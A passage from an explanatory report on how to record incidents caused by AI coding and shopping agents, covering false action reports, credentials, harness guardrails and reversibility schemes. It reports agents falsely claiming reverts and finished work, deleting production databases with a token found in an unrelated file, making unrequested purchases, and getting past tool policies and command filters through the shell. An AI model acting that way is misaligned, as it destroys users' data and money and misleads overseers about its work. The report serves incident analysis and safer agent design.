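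Sometimes there is no branch or merge to record. Oso lists a case in which a customer of Vercel, another hosting service, found unfamiliar code deployed to a team project. An agent had made up the ID of a public code repository and deployed the code from the repository that had that ID. The code turned out to be harmless, but the record would need to include where it came from, since this was the main thing that went wrong.

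### Actions that the agent only reported

When the developer in the `wrangler.toml` case objected to the edit, the agent claimed to have reverted it, but the edit was still there. The agent also said that the diff, a list of differences between the current files and the last saved version, showed no changes.

The agent reported a revert that it had not performed. A coder who relied on the agent's messages would record the revert as completed, while leaving it out would lose the false report, which may have wasted the developer's time. The status "reported but not performed" keeps the agent's claim in the record without counting the revert as an action that took place.

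An agent's false claim that it performed an action can mislead people other than the user. Suppose a shop's customer service agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through and marks the order as refunded, but never instructs the payment company to pay. The record needs two rows. In the first, the operation is "pay" and the status is "reported but not performed". In the second, the operation is "overwrite", the object is the order's status, and the agent completed it.

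The second row matters because an employee who looks up the order will see the false refund entry and may tell the customer to wait for her bank. Because that entry is false, a coder shouldn't use the shop's order system to confirm the refund. Only the payment company or the customer's bank can show whether the money moved.

Reddit users have described similar behaviour. In one post that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, a company measured its agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. In another, an agent reported finishing a job covering 15 files, but it had not properly updated one of them, where it had written a function that nothing used. The coder should split such a job into two rows, one for the 14 files the agent updated and one for the file it only claimed to have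 updated.

Published taxonomies classify false reports in different ways. Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" for an unsupported claim in words, and "fabrication" when the agent also forges evidence, such as a test log. They give the claim about `wrangler.toml` as an example of deception. It would have been fabrication if the agent had typed out an invented diff instead of only describing one. Marking an unpaid order as refunded also seems closer to fabrication.

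Mittal and colleagues classify false reports by what the agent misreported. "Execution misrepresentation" means the agent misreported what it did, and "environment misrepresentation" means it misreported the state of the system. The agent in the `wrangler.toml` case did both, first about the revert and then about the diff. A coder needs the agent's exact words to apply either scheme, so the record should quote them.

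Zhong and colleagues classify how the agent reacted to the harm as carrying on unaware, apologising or lying. Gemini CLI carried on unaware, then apologised. Lying is the hardest to code because a false report can come from a misread result, as when Gemini CLI took an empty folder as proof of success. It is safer to record that the report was false and leave the reason to a separate field.

### What the published taxonomies cannot express

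| Taxonomy | What the categories describe | What they cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Operations on files, and where the harm occurred | Purchases, messages to people, deployment |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Types of failure in coding tools | The operation separately from its authorisation and permanence |
| Mittal and colleagues | Ways in which the agent departed from the user's expectations | The operation, object and environment in most cases |
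| OECD harm types | The kind of harm | How the agent caused it |

Zhong and colleagues' operations (write, delete and leak) are the easiest to apply, because they describe changes without judging them. They are also the narrowest, because the study was about files, and they don't cover the eggs or the Meta forum post. "Write" also includes both creating a file and overwriting one, although only overwriting destroys something.

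Al Hasan and Biswas cover much more, with 33 types of risk. Their "resource overprovisioning" type fits the Azure database exactly. But they define "destructive operations" as irreversible commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorisation, which combines what the agent did, whether it could be undone and whether it was authorised under one label. The Replit deletion would not strictly qualify, because the rollback worked. Neither would a deletion that the user had approved and later regretted. Gemini CLI's move commands are a borderline case, since such commands are normally reversible and these were irreversible only because the folder was missing.

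Mittal and colleagues' taxonomy, by contrast, can cover almost any kind of action, because its 23 categories describe how the agent treated the user. "Under-escalation", for example, means that the agent did something consequential without asking first. That fits the egg purchase and the Meta post, and it would also fit a deleted database. Someone who searched for it would find all of these, with no way to separate a $31 grocery order from the loss of a company's records. Only "exposure of information" comes close to naming an operation.

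The OECD's entry on Gemini CLI accurately classifies the loss as harm to property, but that label doesn't describe what the agent did. It would also apply if a robot had physically damaged Gupta's laptop.

Coders could keep these categories and add the operation fields to them. For Fowler's case, they could record "under-escalation" to explain why he was upset and "pay, $31.43, Instacart, completed" to describe what happened to his money.

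But the seven operations don't cover an agent that simply keeps running. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that noticed a process overloading the computer's processor and responded by starting more background servers, which a coder could record as "create". Mittal and colleagues found many complaints about agents that kept running, and using up resources, long after they had stopped making progress. An agent that runs all night to no purpose may not have created, changed or sent anything, so recording what it did would require an eighth value, such as "run", with the running time as the amount.

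## How can a record describe what the agent was permitted to do?

The record of the egg purchase would look the same if Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator to buy the eggs. It became an incident because the agent could do more than he had told it to do. News reports tend to cover that difference with a single word, such as "unauthorised" or "access", which can refer to any of four things:

- What the credentials allowed. A credential is anything that proves to another system who is asking, such as a password, a logged-in browser or an access token. Fowler had logged Operator in to shops that stored his card, so it could pay.
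- What the harness allowed. Operator's software could have held the order until Fowler confirmed it, but it let the order through.
- What a person had authorised. Fowler had asked for a search, not a purchase.
- What the task needed. Comparing prices takes a delivery address and perhaps a full basket. It doesn't take a card.

An agent's permissions consist of its credentials and its harness settings. The credentials can be judged against what the task needs, because any access beyond that adds risk without helping the user.

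### Permission and authorisation

Permission and authorisation can each be present without the other:

| | A person had authorised the action | Nobody had authorised the action |
|---|---|---|
| The software let the agent do it | Gemini CLI moved Gupta's files at his request, and he lost all but one | Replit's agent deleted live records during a code freeze |
| The software stopped the agent | A user asks an agent to run a project's tests, and a security setting blocks them | An agent tries to delete customer data against instructions, using a password that works only on the test copy |

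Incident databases mostly contain cases from the top row and miss many mishaps that ended well. They may also undercount authorised losses. Zhong and colleagues, for example, left out reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

A code freeze stated only in a chat, like Lemkin's, belongs under authorisation, because it doesn't change what the database will accept from the agent. If he had revoked the agent's password instead, the freeze would have belonged under permission. Recording the Replit case as "not permitted" would lead readers to think that a technical control had failed, when there was none.

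The same applies to the rules that developers write into a project's settings and that harness makers put in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In 56 of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the model had not followed explicit instructions. It ignored them in 38 reports. In 28 reports, some of which are also among the 38, the harness had shortened a long session and the instructions were no longer in the text available to the model. A coder should still enter "forbidden" for an instruction that dropped out, since the user had not withdrawn it. But the loss is worth recording separately, because a model that follows instructions better would not fix the problem.

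A record could describe most cases with four values: requested, implied, not covered and forbidden. "Authorised" and "forbidden" alone are too few, because a user who asks an agent to fix a bug has implicitly authorised edits to the code but has probably said nothing about deleting a database. The record should also quote the instruction and name the person who gave it, because that person may not have had the authority to permit the action.

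Permission also needs a third value, "got around a control", alongside "allowed" and "blocked". Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to external systems. If permission means whatever the software technically let the agent do, every successful break-in counts as permitted. The third value would separate break-ins from cases in which the agent used access it already had.

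### The fields

The record could hold these fields for each action:

- Identity: the user's account, the agent's own account, or someone else's
- Credential source: supplied for the task, already available in the session, or found by the agent
- Credential scope: the systems, environments and operations it covered, and which of them the task needed
- Authorisation: requested, implied, not covered or forbidden
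- Approval: whether the software required it, who or what gave it, and what the request for approval showed
- Separation: one shared environment, separate environments that one credential could reach, or separate environments with separate credentials

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend documenting the identity used for each tool call. An agent may act on behalf of a user, with all of that user's access, or under a separate account with its own permissions. If the agent uses a developer's account, the hosting company's log may not show whether the agent or the developer deleted a server. An agent with its own account leaves separate log entries, and its owner can cut off its access without locking out the developer.

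When one agent hands work to another, the record should name both whoever started the task and the account that carried out the action, because the error may be in the original request, the handover or the second agent's work.

For scope, the coder should list everything the credential allowed, even if the agent used only a small part of it. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents' tools to permissions on Android phones, where apps often request more permissions than they use. The agent's unused permissions didn't cause the incident, but they show how much worse it could have been.

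The separation field needs three values because a company can have a staging system and still leave its live data exposed. Replit's apps had one database for both testing and live use. A company with two databases that share a password is only slightly better off, since an agent working on the test database can still delete the live one.

### Three guardrails in coding harnesses

Coding harnesses limit agents in three main ways. One is a tool policy, which covers the harness's built-in tools, such as those for reading and editing files. The harness performs these operations itself, so it can check which file the agent is trying to access and then allow the request, refuse it or ask the user.

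Agents usually also have a shell, a command line where they can run any program, and tool policies don't apply there. If the policy stops an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, the agent may be able to display the same file with `cat`, a standard shell command. Zhong and colleagues found such loopholes in 77 of their 290 reports.

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks for approval. A harmful command can get past the filter if the agent uses one of the many alternatives to a blocked `rm`, or joins the harmful command to a harmless one on the same line. In 52 reports, a filter that missed the effect of a command contributed to the incident.

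A sandbox restricts which files a command can reach, however the agent words the command. The sandbox is therefore harder to get around, but it can also block legitimate work, such as building a project or running its tests. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer often enough may turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can damage any file it is allowed to change. Poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 reports.

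The defaults vary a good deal between the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared:

| Harness | Built-in tools outside the project folder | Default filter rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Ask before reading, refuse to write | 120 | On, but the user can rerun a failed command outside it |
| OpenCode | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
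| Cursor | Allow | None | On, but the user can rerun a failed command outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

To establish what an agent could do, a coder therefore needs to know the harness's version and its settings at the time, as well as its name, because users change the defaults. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

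### Approval

"Approval enabled" in a record is weak evidence that a person approved a particular action. It means that the harness would have asked a person about some actions, but a filter may have classed the command as safe and let it through. The user may also have switched on a mode that approves everything, which some users call "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues found automatic approval in 80 of their 290 reports, and explain that the alternative can be hundreds of approval prompts in one session.

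Even a person who reads the permission prompt may not learn much from it. In one example from the study, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command for editing files in place. A user who accepted that offer would have lost the chance to review later edits made with that command.

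Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to judge, since they may run a script the user hasn't read. Prompts that gave the user too little information contributed to 31 reports.

The approval field should record whether the harness requested approval for this particular action, whether the response came from a person or a standing rule, and whether the prompt showed a command, a list of affected files or a preview of the result. A coder shouldn't treat approval as proof of authorisation. If a user approves `python3 setup.py` and the script wipes her home folder, the coder should record that she approved the command, but mark authorisation for the deletion as "not covered".

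### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging. It ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) on the hosting provider Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions.

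The volume held the production database. Railway's volume backups went with it, because they were stored in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Neither Crane nor Railway's statement, published four days after the deletion, makes clear whether the environments did share it or the agent picked the wrong volume.

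#### The task and the authorisation

The accounts differ on what went wrong. The OECD entry attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", which suggests that the agent misunderstood its instructions. Crane says the agent ran into an obstacle and went beyond its instructions. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, says PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure rather than keeping it in a test environment. The agent did end up acting on live infrastructure, but Crane says it was assigned to staging.

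Railway agrees with Crane about the authorisation. Its employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and that it chose deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

It is less clear whether anyone had forbidden the deletion. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. But the agent treated the rule as covering the deletion. Crane writes that the quotation was consistent with Cursor's published rules and his own project's rules, but he doesn't reproduce the project's rules. The safer value to record is "not covered", with the quoted rule beside it. A coder who saw the full rules might have good reason to change the value to "forbidden".

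#### The token

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says he did not know it could also delete volumes. He claims that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token therefore gave full control.

Abdelwahab contradicts part of this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

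Crane seems to have been right about operations, though. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer, dimau, later asked for a token that could only read data, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none. The custom domains presumably belonged to the production system, so a token limited to production might have managed them and still been able to delete the production volume. A scope field that recorded only "too broad" would omit the most useful detail, which is that PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and nothing else.

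Sources also disagree about whether anyone gave the agent access. Jacobs writes that it "was allowed" to operate with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave it access. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had been "granted" a token with full permissions, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Information Age quotes Crane's reply to critics: "Didn't give it access, it found it".

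Abdelwahab's statement and Railway's changelog, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), both support Crane on this point. They say that the agent found the token on the user's or developer's machine, so the source of the credential is "found by the agent". Nobody meant the agent to have that access, but its permission is still "allowed" because no control stopped the agent from opening the file and Railway accepted the token.

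#### The missing approval

Crane complains that Railway's API carried out the deletion without a confirmation prompt. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, showed a confirmation prompt before deleting a project and kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, whereas the API deleted volumes immediately.

Railway knew about the difference. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted the API documentation on this point.

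Crane doesn't say in his post whether Cursor asked for approval before it ran the command, or whether he had turned such prompts off. He cites Cursor's marketing, which describes guardrails against destructive commands, but that isn't evidence of the settings on his machine. The approval field should therefore have two entries, "not required" for Railway's API and "unknown" for Cursor.

#### The final loss

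In his first post, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and that everything entered since was gone. He had spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

The data could be recovered. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April, probably because of a time zone difference. Crane said that Cooper had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane got in touch. The data was restored about two days after the deletion.

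Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the API request had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware writes that the data was recovered "apparently in full".

Jacobs nevertheless describes the loss of data from the intervening months as permanent, and Techzine says the data could not be fully recovered. Both articles match Crane's first post and don't mention the recovery. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes Crane's description of the rebuilding and Railway's confirmation that it had restored the data.

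Coders who relied on different accounts would produce quite different records:

| Field | Crane's first post | Railway's statement | Jacobs | Value to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging | Fixing something unrelated | Routine task on live infrastructure | Staging task, details unknown |
| Identity | Token created by Crane | Customer's account | Not stated | User's account |
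| Credential source | Found in an unrelated file | Found on the user's machine | Access "allowed" | Found by the agent |
| Credential scope | Everything; no narrower tokens existed | Whole account; narrower tokens existed | Broad | Whole account; the task needed staging only |
| Authorisation | Nobody asked for it; rules broken | Not told to delete | Nobody requested it | Not covered |
| Approval | None required by the API | None mentioned | None required by the API | API: not required; Cursor: unknown |
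| Separation | One token reached both environments | Environments available, but the token covered the whole account | Weak | Separate environments, one credential |
| Data lost | Three months | None | Three months | Restored after about two days, apparently in full |

Railway has since made the API keep deleted volumes for 48 hours too. This makes a similar mistake easier to undo, but a token for the whole account still has permission to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connector for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent with the connector could still call the API directly if it found an old token on the same computer, as this one did, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using the connector cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

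### The AWS outage and Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025 that press reports linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to delete and recreate an environment. According to the report, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve its work.

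Amazon disputed the emphasis, attributing the outage to user error and misconfigured access controls. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

| Field | Press account | Amazon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Engineer's permissions, inherited by the agent | Engineer's permissions |
| Credential scope | Same as the engineer's | Broader than Amazon intended |
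| Authorisation | Engineers let the agent make changes; deletion unclear | Unclear |
| Approval | No second person required | Kiro asks by default; this action unclear |

The two accounts are easier to reconcile in these fields than in a headline, because an agent can inherit an engineer's permissions and those permissions can also be too broad. The accounts differ on whether to blame the engineer or the agent, but a coder doesn't have to decide that to fill in the fields.

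Amazon's point about Kiro's default doesn't establish whether Kiro asked about this deletion, or whether the engineer understood from the prompt that a live service would go down, so the coder has to leave the most important approval value blank. If the engineer approved the deletion, the coder would also need to know whether AWS allowed one engineer to make that decision alone. Amazon said it introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the outage, which suggests that one engineer's approval was enough at the time.

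## When does an action count as reversible?

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program searches for a series of steps towards a goal. Researchers in this field call an action reversible in a given state if some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly that state.

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, apply the definition to STRIPS, a simple planning language. In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can happen), a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. If action a happens in state s, the new state is:

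a[s] = (s minus the facts that a deletes) plus the facts that a adds

An action a is reversible in a state s if some sequence of available actions, π, leads from the resulting state, a[s], back to s, so that π[a[s]] = s.

The paper's smallest example has one fact and two actions. The first action adds the fact and is always possible. The second deletes the fact and is possible only when the fact is true. Suppose the fact is "Ann is on the mailing list". Removing Ann is always reversible, because she must have been on the list and adding her puts her back. Adding Ann is harder to undo, because the right response depends on whether she was already on the list. If she was not, removing her restores the old state, but if she was, adding her changed nothing and removing her would be a mistake.

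Faber and colleagues call an action uniformly reversible if a single sequence of actions undoes it in every state of a chosen set. Adding Ann is not uniformly reversible over all states, but it is over any set of states in which she was absent. So to tell whether an action is reversible, someone has to know what the state was before, not just that an undo command exists.

### Why yes or no is too coarse

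Under the planning definition, paying a bill that the payee will refund tomorrow and losing a photograph that nobody can ever recover are both irreversible. The difference would matter to the person who lost the money or the photograph.

Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on which facts the model includes. A payment is reversible if the model includes only the bank balance, since a full refund restores it, but irreversible if the model also includes the bank statement, which now has two extra entries. Real systems keep many records of this kind, so a strict coder could mark nearly every action irreversible.

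Database researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of database changes that either all happen or don't happen at all. Long transactions hold on to parts of the database and delay shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other transactions could run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole saga finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. For example, if a travel agency's saga books a flight and a hotel but no rental car is available, compensating transactions cancel the hotel and the flight.

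Restoring the old state wouldn't work here, because other transactions may already have used the new data. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop can refund her or give her store credit, and its policy determines whether it also cancels the order and takes her off the list. The result has to be consistent, but it may differ from what would have happened if she had never bought the goods.

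An incident record needs separate values for restoration, which returns the affected state to exactly what it was, and compensation, which offsets an effect without erasing it. Recording both as "reversed" would hide effects such as cancellation fees, store credit or an unwanted order with a supplier.

### Three schemes for agents

In 2026, three research groups published schemes that adapt these ideas to AI agents. They designed all three for use before or during a task, to help decide what an agent may do or how it should change course.

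#### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, wanted to know what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent (I): the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- Reversible (R): another action undoes it exactly, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
- Compensable (K): no exact undo exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
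- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Their examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the first class, because an idempotent action is normally one that has the same result whether it happens once or twice. Deleting a file fits that description, yet it changes something. The class actually covers actions that have no effect. One example given of a reversible action, setting a flag and then unsetting it, has the same problem as adding Ann to the list, because unsetting the flag restores the original state only if the flag was unset to begin with.

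If a user's new wishes conflict with something the agent has already done, the remedy depends on the action's class. A class I action needs no correction, a class R action must be undone, and a class K action must be compensated for. After a class X action, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the user. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model cannot avoid these consequences once the agent has acted. Better tools could, for example if a booking service added a way to cancel.

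They summarise a task's tools with a reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (number of tools in classes I and R) ÷ (number of tools available for task T)

Suppose an AI travel agent has eight tools. Four only look things up (I), two create and edit drafts (R), one books tickets that can be cancelled for a fee (K), and one makes final bank transfers (X). Six of the eight tools are marked I or R, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

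The ratio is calculated from the tools available to an agent, not the actions it takes. An agent with a ratio of 0.75 has the same ratio whether it makes 20 calls to look up flights or 20 bank transfers. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless derive from it that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs, or at least five in a run of 20. This holds only if the agent uses its K and X tools at least as often as their share of the toolset, and an agent that makes 19 calls to compare flights and one to book a ticket doesn't. For an incident record, the ratio is much less useful than the class of the action that went wrong.

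#### POLAR's graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check for agents that handle customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a way to undo the change and gives it a score from 0 to 1. It relies on relations between tools that a person, called the curator, has written down in advance:

| Tier | What the curator declared | Score |
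|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the action | w |
| T2 | The tool can undo its own effect if a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool offsets the action at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as a sent message | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the declaration, from just above 0 to 1. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, a compensable action scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

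POLAR gives a sequence of actions the score of its lowest-scoring step and rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. Three steps with scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.855 would therefore pass with a score of 0.855. If the agent also emailed a customer, the sequence's score would drop to 0.

The airline tools have no T1 relation. Rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so Kang and colleagues treat the rebooking as compensation.

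The scores look more precise than they are. Kang and colleagues found only four values among 979 plans that POLAR had approved: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The formula also combines confidence with loss, so 0.81 can mean either an exact undo that the curator is 81% sure of or a fully certain undo that loses 19% of the value. Someone reading an incident record would want to know which it was. Because only the weakest step counts, a plan with ten steps that each lose 10% scores the same as a plan with one such step.

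An action with a low score may still be welcome. POLAR refused many product returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the shop's system, although customers may well have asked for them.

#### Five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
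|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The prior state can be restored exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without approval |

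They set three conditions for exact restoration. First, someone or something must have saved the prior state in full. Second, the actor must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every deleted value can meet the first condition, but an agent without permission to write the values back can't use it to restore them.

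If an action has several effects, the worst one determines the class. R3 also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects, however easy they are to undo. Revoking a colleague's password would be R3 even if the agent could issue a new one within seconds.

### Four actions under each scheme

The schemes agree on some everyday actions and disagree on others:

| Action | Planning definition | Zhai and colleagues | POLAR | Waghmare and Sufi |
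|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a row that has a backup | Reversible | R | T1, score w | R1 |
| Paying a refundable bill | Not reversible, if the statement counts | K | T3, score w × (1 − loss) | R2 |
| Emailing a stranger | Not reversible | K | T5, score 0 | R4 |
| Committing code | Usually reversible | R | T1, score w | R1 |

The email row follows the papers' own examples and rules. Waghmare and Sufi give the draft label R1 to a tool for committing code. The other values come from applying the definitions and rest on several assumptions.

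Deleting the row counts as reversible only if the backup contains its latest version and the agent has a tool that can restore it. Without that tool, POLAR would find no way to undo the deletion and would refuse it, even if a backup existed.

The bill is compensable because the payee has promised a refund. Without that promise, it would be closer to the settled transaction that Zhai and colleagues call irreversible. POLAR's score would depend on how the curator rated the loss, which might be zero if the refund is full or large if the payee deducts a cancellation fee.

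Committing code saves a version of a project in its history, usually on the developer's own machine, and git has commands for undoing a commit. Waghmare and Sufi found an exception to their own label, because the undo they had documented did not fully restore an unfinished merge. Pushing the commit to a public site also changes its class. If the commit contains a password, strangers may copy the password before anyone deletes it, so the third condition for R1 no longer holds.

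### Backups, deadlines and helpers

The class of a deletion can change without any change to the command. These are the values that the deleted row would get from Waghmare and Sufi's criteria in different circumstances:

| Circumstances | Class |
|---|---|
| The agent can restore an up-to-date backup itself | R1 |
| The backup is a day old, and re-entering the missing data has a known, acceptable cost | R2 |
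| Only the hosting provider's staff can reach the backup | R3 |
| The backup expired yesterday, and no other copy exists | R4 |

An agent's developers can sometimes move an action into a more reversible class by saving a copy of the data first. Waghmare and Sufi allow this for changes to private data, provided that the software confirms the copy before the action starts. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class. They don't allow it for disclosures, because saving a copy of an email doesn't undo the fact that someone has read it.

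Whether an action is reversible can also depend on a deadline. If a payee accepts refund requests for 14 days, the payment is compensable during that time and may be irreversible afterward. The coder should record both the deadline and the date someone noticed the problem, because a two-week refund period does not help a user who finds the charge after a month.

Stopping an ongoing charge doesn't recover the money already charged. The developer whose agent set up the oversized Azure database could have stopped future charges at any time by deleting it, but any refund of past charges would have been up to Microsoft and subject to a separate deadline.

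Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on whose abilities the coder considers. Waghmare and Sufi judge reversibility by the authority and recovery tools of the actor in question. In the PocketOS incident, only Railway could restore the deleted volume, so the deletion was at best R3 for Crane. If a record gives only the class, readers can't tell which actor it applies to.

R3 is therefore awkward for incident records. It combines the question of who must help with the kind of thing affected, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this themselves. It would be simpler to use the values "no effect", "restorable", "compensable", "irreversible" and "unknown", and to record the helper and the deadline separately:

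| Field | Replit deletion | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility of the data loss | Restorable | Restorable |
| Who could restore it | The user, with Replit's rollback control | The hosting provider |
| Deadline | Typically up to seven days | Unknown |
| Basis | The feature's description; the rollback worked | Railway restored the data |

Both deletions get the same main value, "hard to recover", but Lemkin could act at once while Crane had to wait for Railway. A platform could prevent that wait by giving customers access to its backups, but a reader wouldn't learn this from the main value alone.

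The fields apply to one effect at a time. Restoring PocketOS's data did not undo the outage its customers had already experienced. If a coder classified the incident by its worst effect, the outage would make the whole incident count as irreversible, and the record would not show that the data was recovered.

### Can a correction undo an email?

The schemes disagree most about messages. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface for supervising agents, likewise treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can offset. POLAR gives outbound messages a score of 0, and Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

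Both positions make sense, but for different emails. If an agent sends a client the wrong meeting time, a correction ten minutes later fixes nearly everything that matters, because true information replaces the false belief. If it sends the client another client's medical records, no later message can remove the knowledge that the client should not have.

A coder could record "compensable" when the harm came from an error that a correction would fix, and "irreversible" when it came from the disclosure itself. Some messages need both values. For example, an email with the wrong price and a confidential discount list has two effects, and each should have its own row.

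This rule requires the coder to judge the content, which Waghmare and Sufi's simpler rule does not. Their rule is probably better for a program that must decide in advance whether to let an agent send an email, because the program may not be able to distinguish a harmless mistake from a leaked secret. A coder reviewing an incident usually knows more about what the message contained and how the recipient reacted.

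Even the simpler rule is hard to apply when a change triggers a notification. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by how recoverable it is and treat the notification as incidental. If an agent cancels an order and the shop's system automatically emails the customer, the class depends only on the cancellation. If the agent writes the same email itself, that action is R4, even though the customer reads the same words. Recording the cancellation and the email in separate rows, whichever program sent the email, would avoid the problem.

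It can also be unclear who counts as an outsider. The Meta incident exposed data to the company's own engineers, and closing their access could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the data. For disclosures, "outsider" should therefore mean anyone not authorised to see the information, including employees.

### The class of a tool and the effect of an action

A reversibility class assigned in advance is a prediction of what will happen when a tool is used. Waghmare and Sufi explicitly assume that the call succeeds as requested and leave out malfunctions, but that assumption often fails in incidents.

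For example, a tool for moving files would deserve a favourable reversibility class, but a coder who copied that class into the record of the Gemini CLI incident would have marked a real loss as restorable.

Errors in the other direction are just as likely, because a cautious classification has to cover the worst a tool can do. Waghmare and Sufi label a general tool for changing database records R4 because its changes take effect immediately and may destroy the only copy of some data. But a particular change made with that tool may be easy to reverse if the software saved the old values first.

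Documentation can also make an action look less reversible than it is. Anyone labelling Railway's API from its documentation would have marked deleting a volume as "irreversible", yet Railway restored PocketOS's data.

When there isn't enough information to judge whether an action was reversible, an incident record should say "unknown". Waghmare and Sufi assign R4 to any tool that their software doesn't recognise, which is a sensible precaution because it makes the agent ask before acting. In an incident record, the same default would record every gap in a news report as a permanent loss and inflate the count of irreversible incidents.

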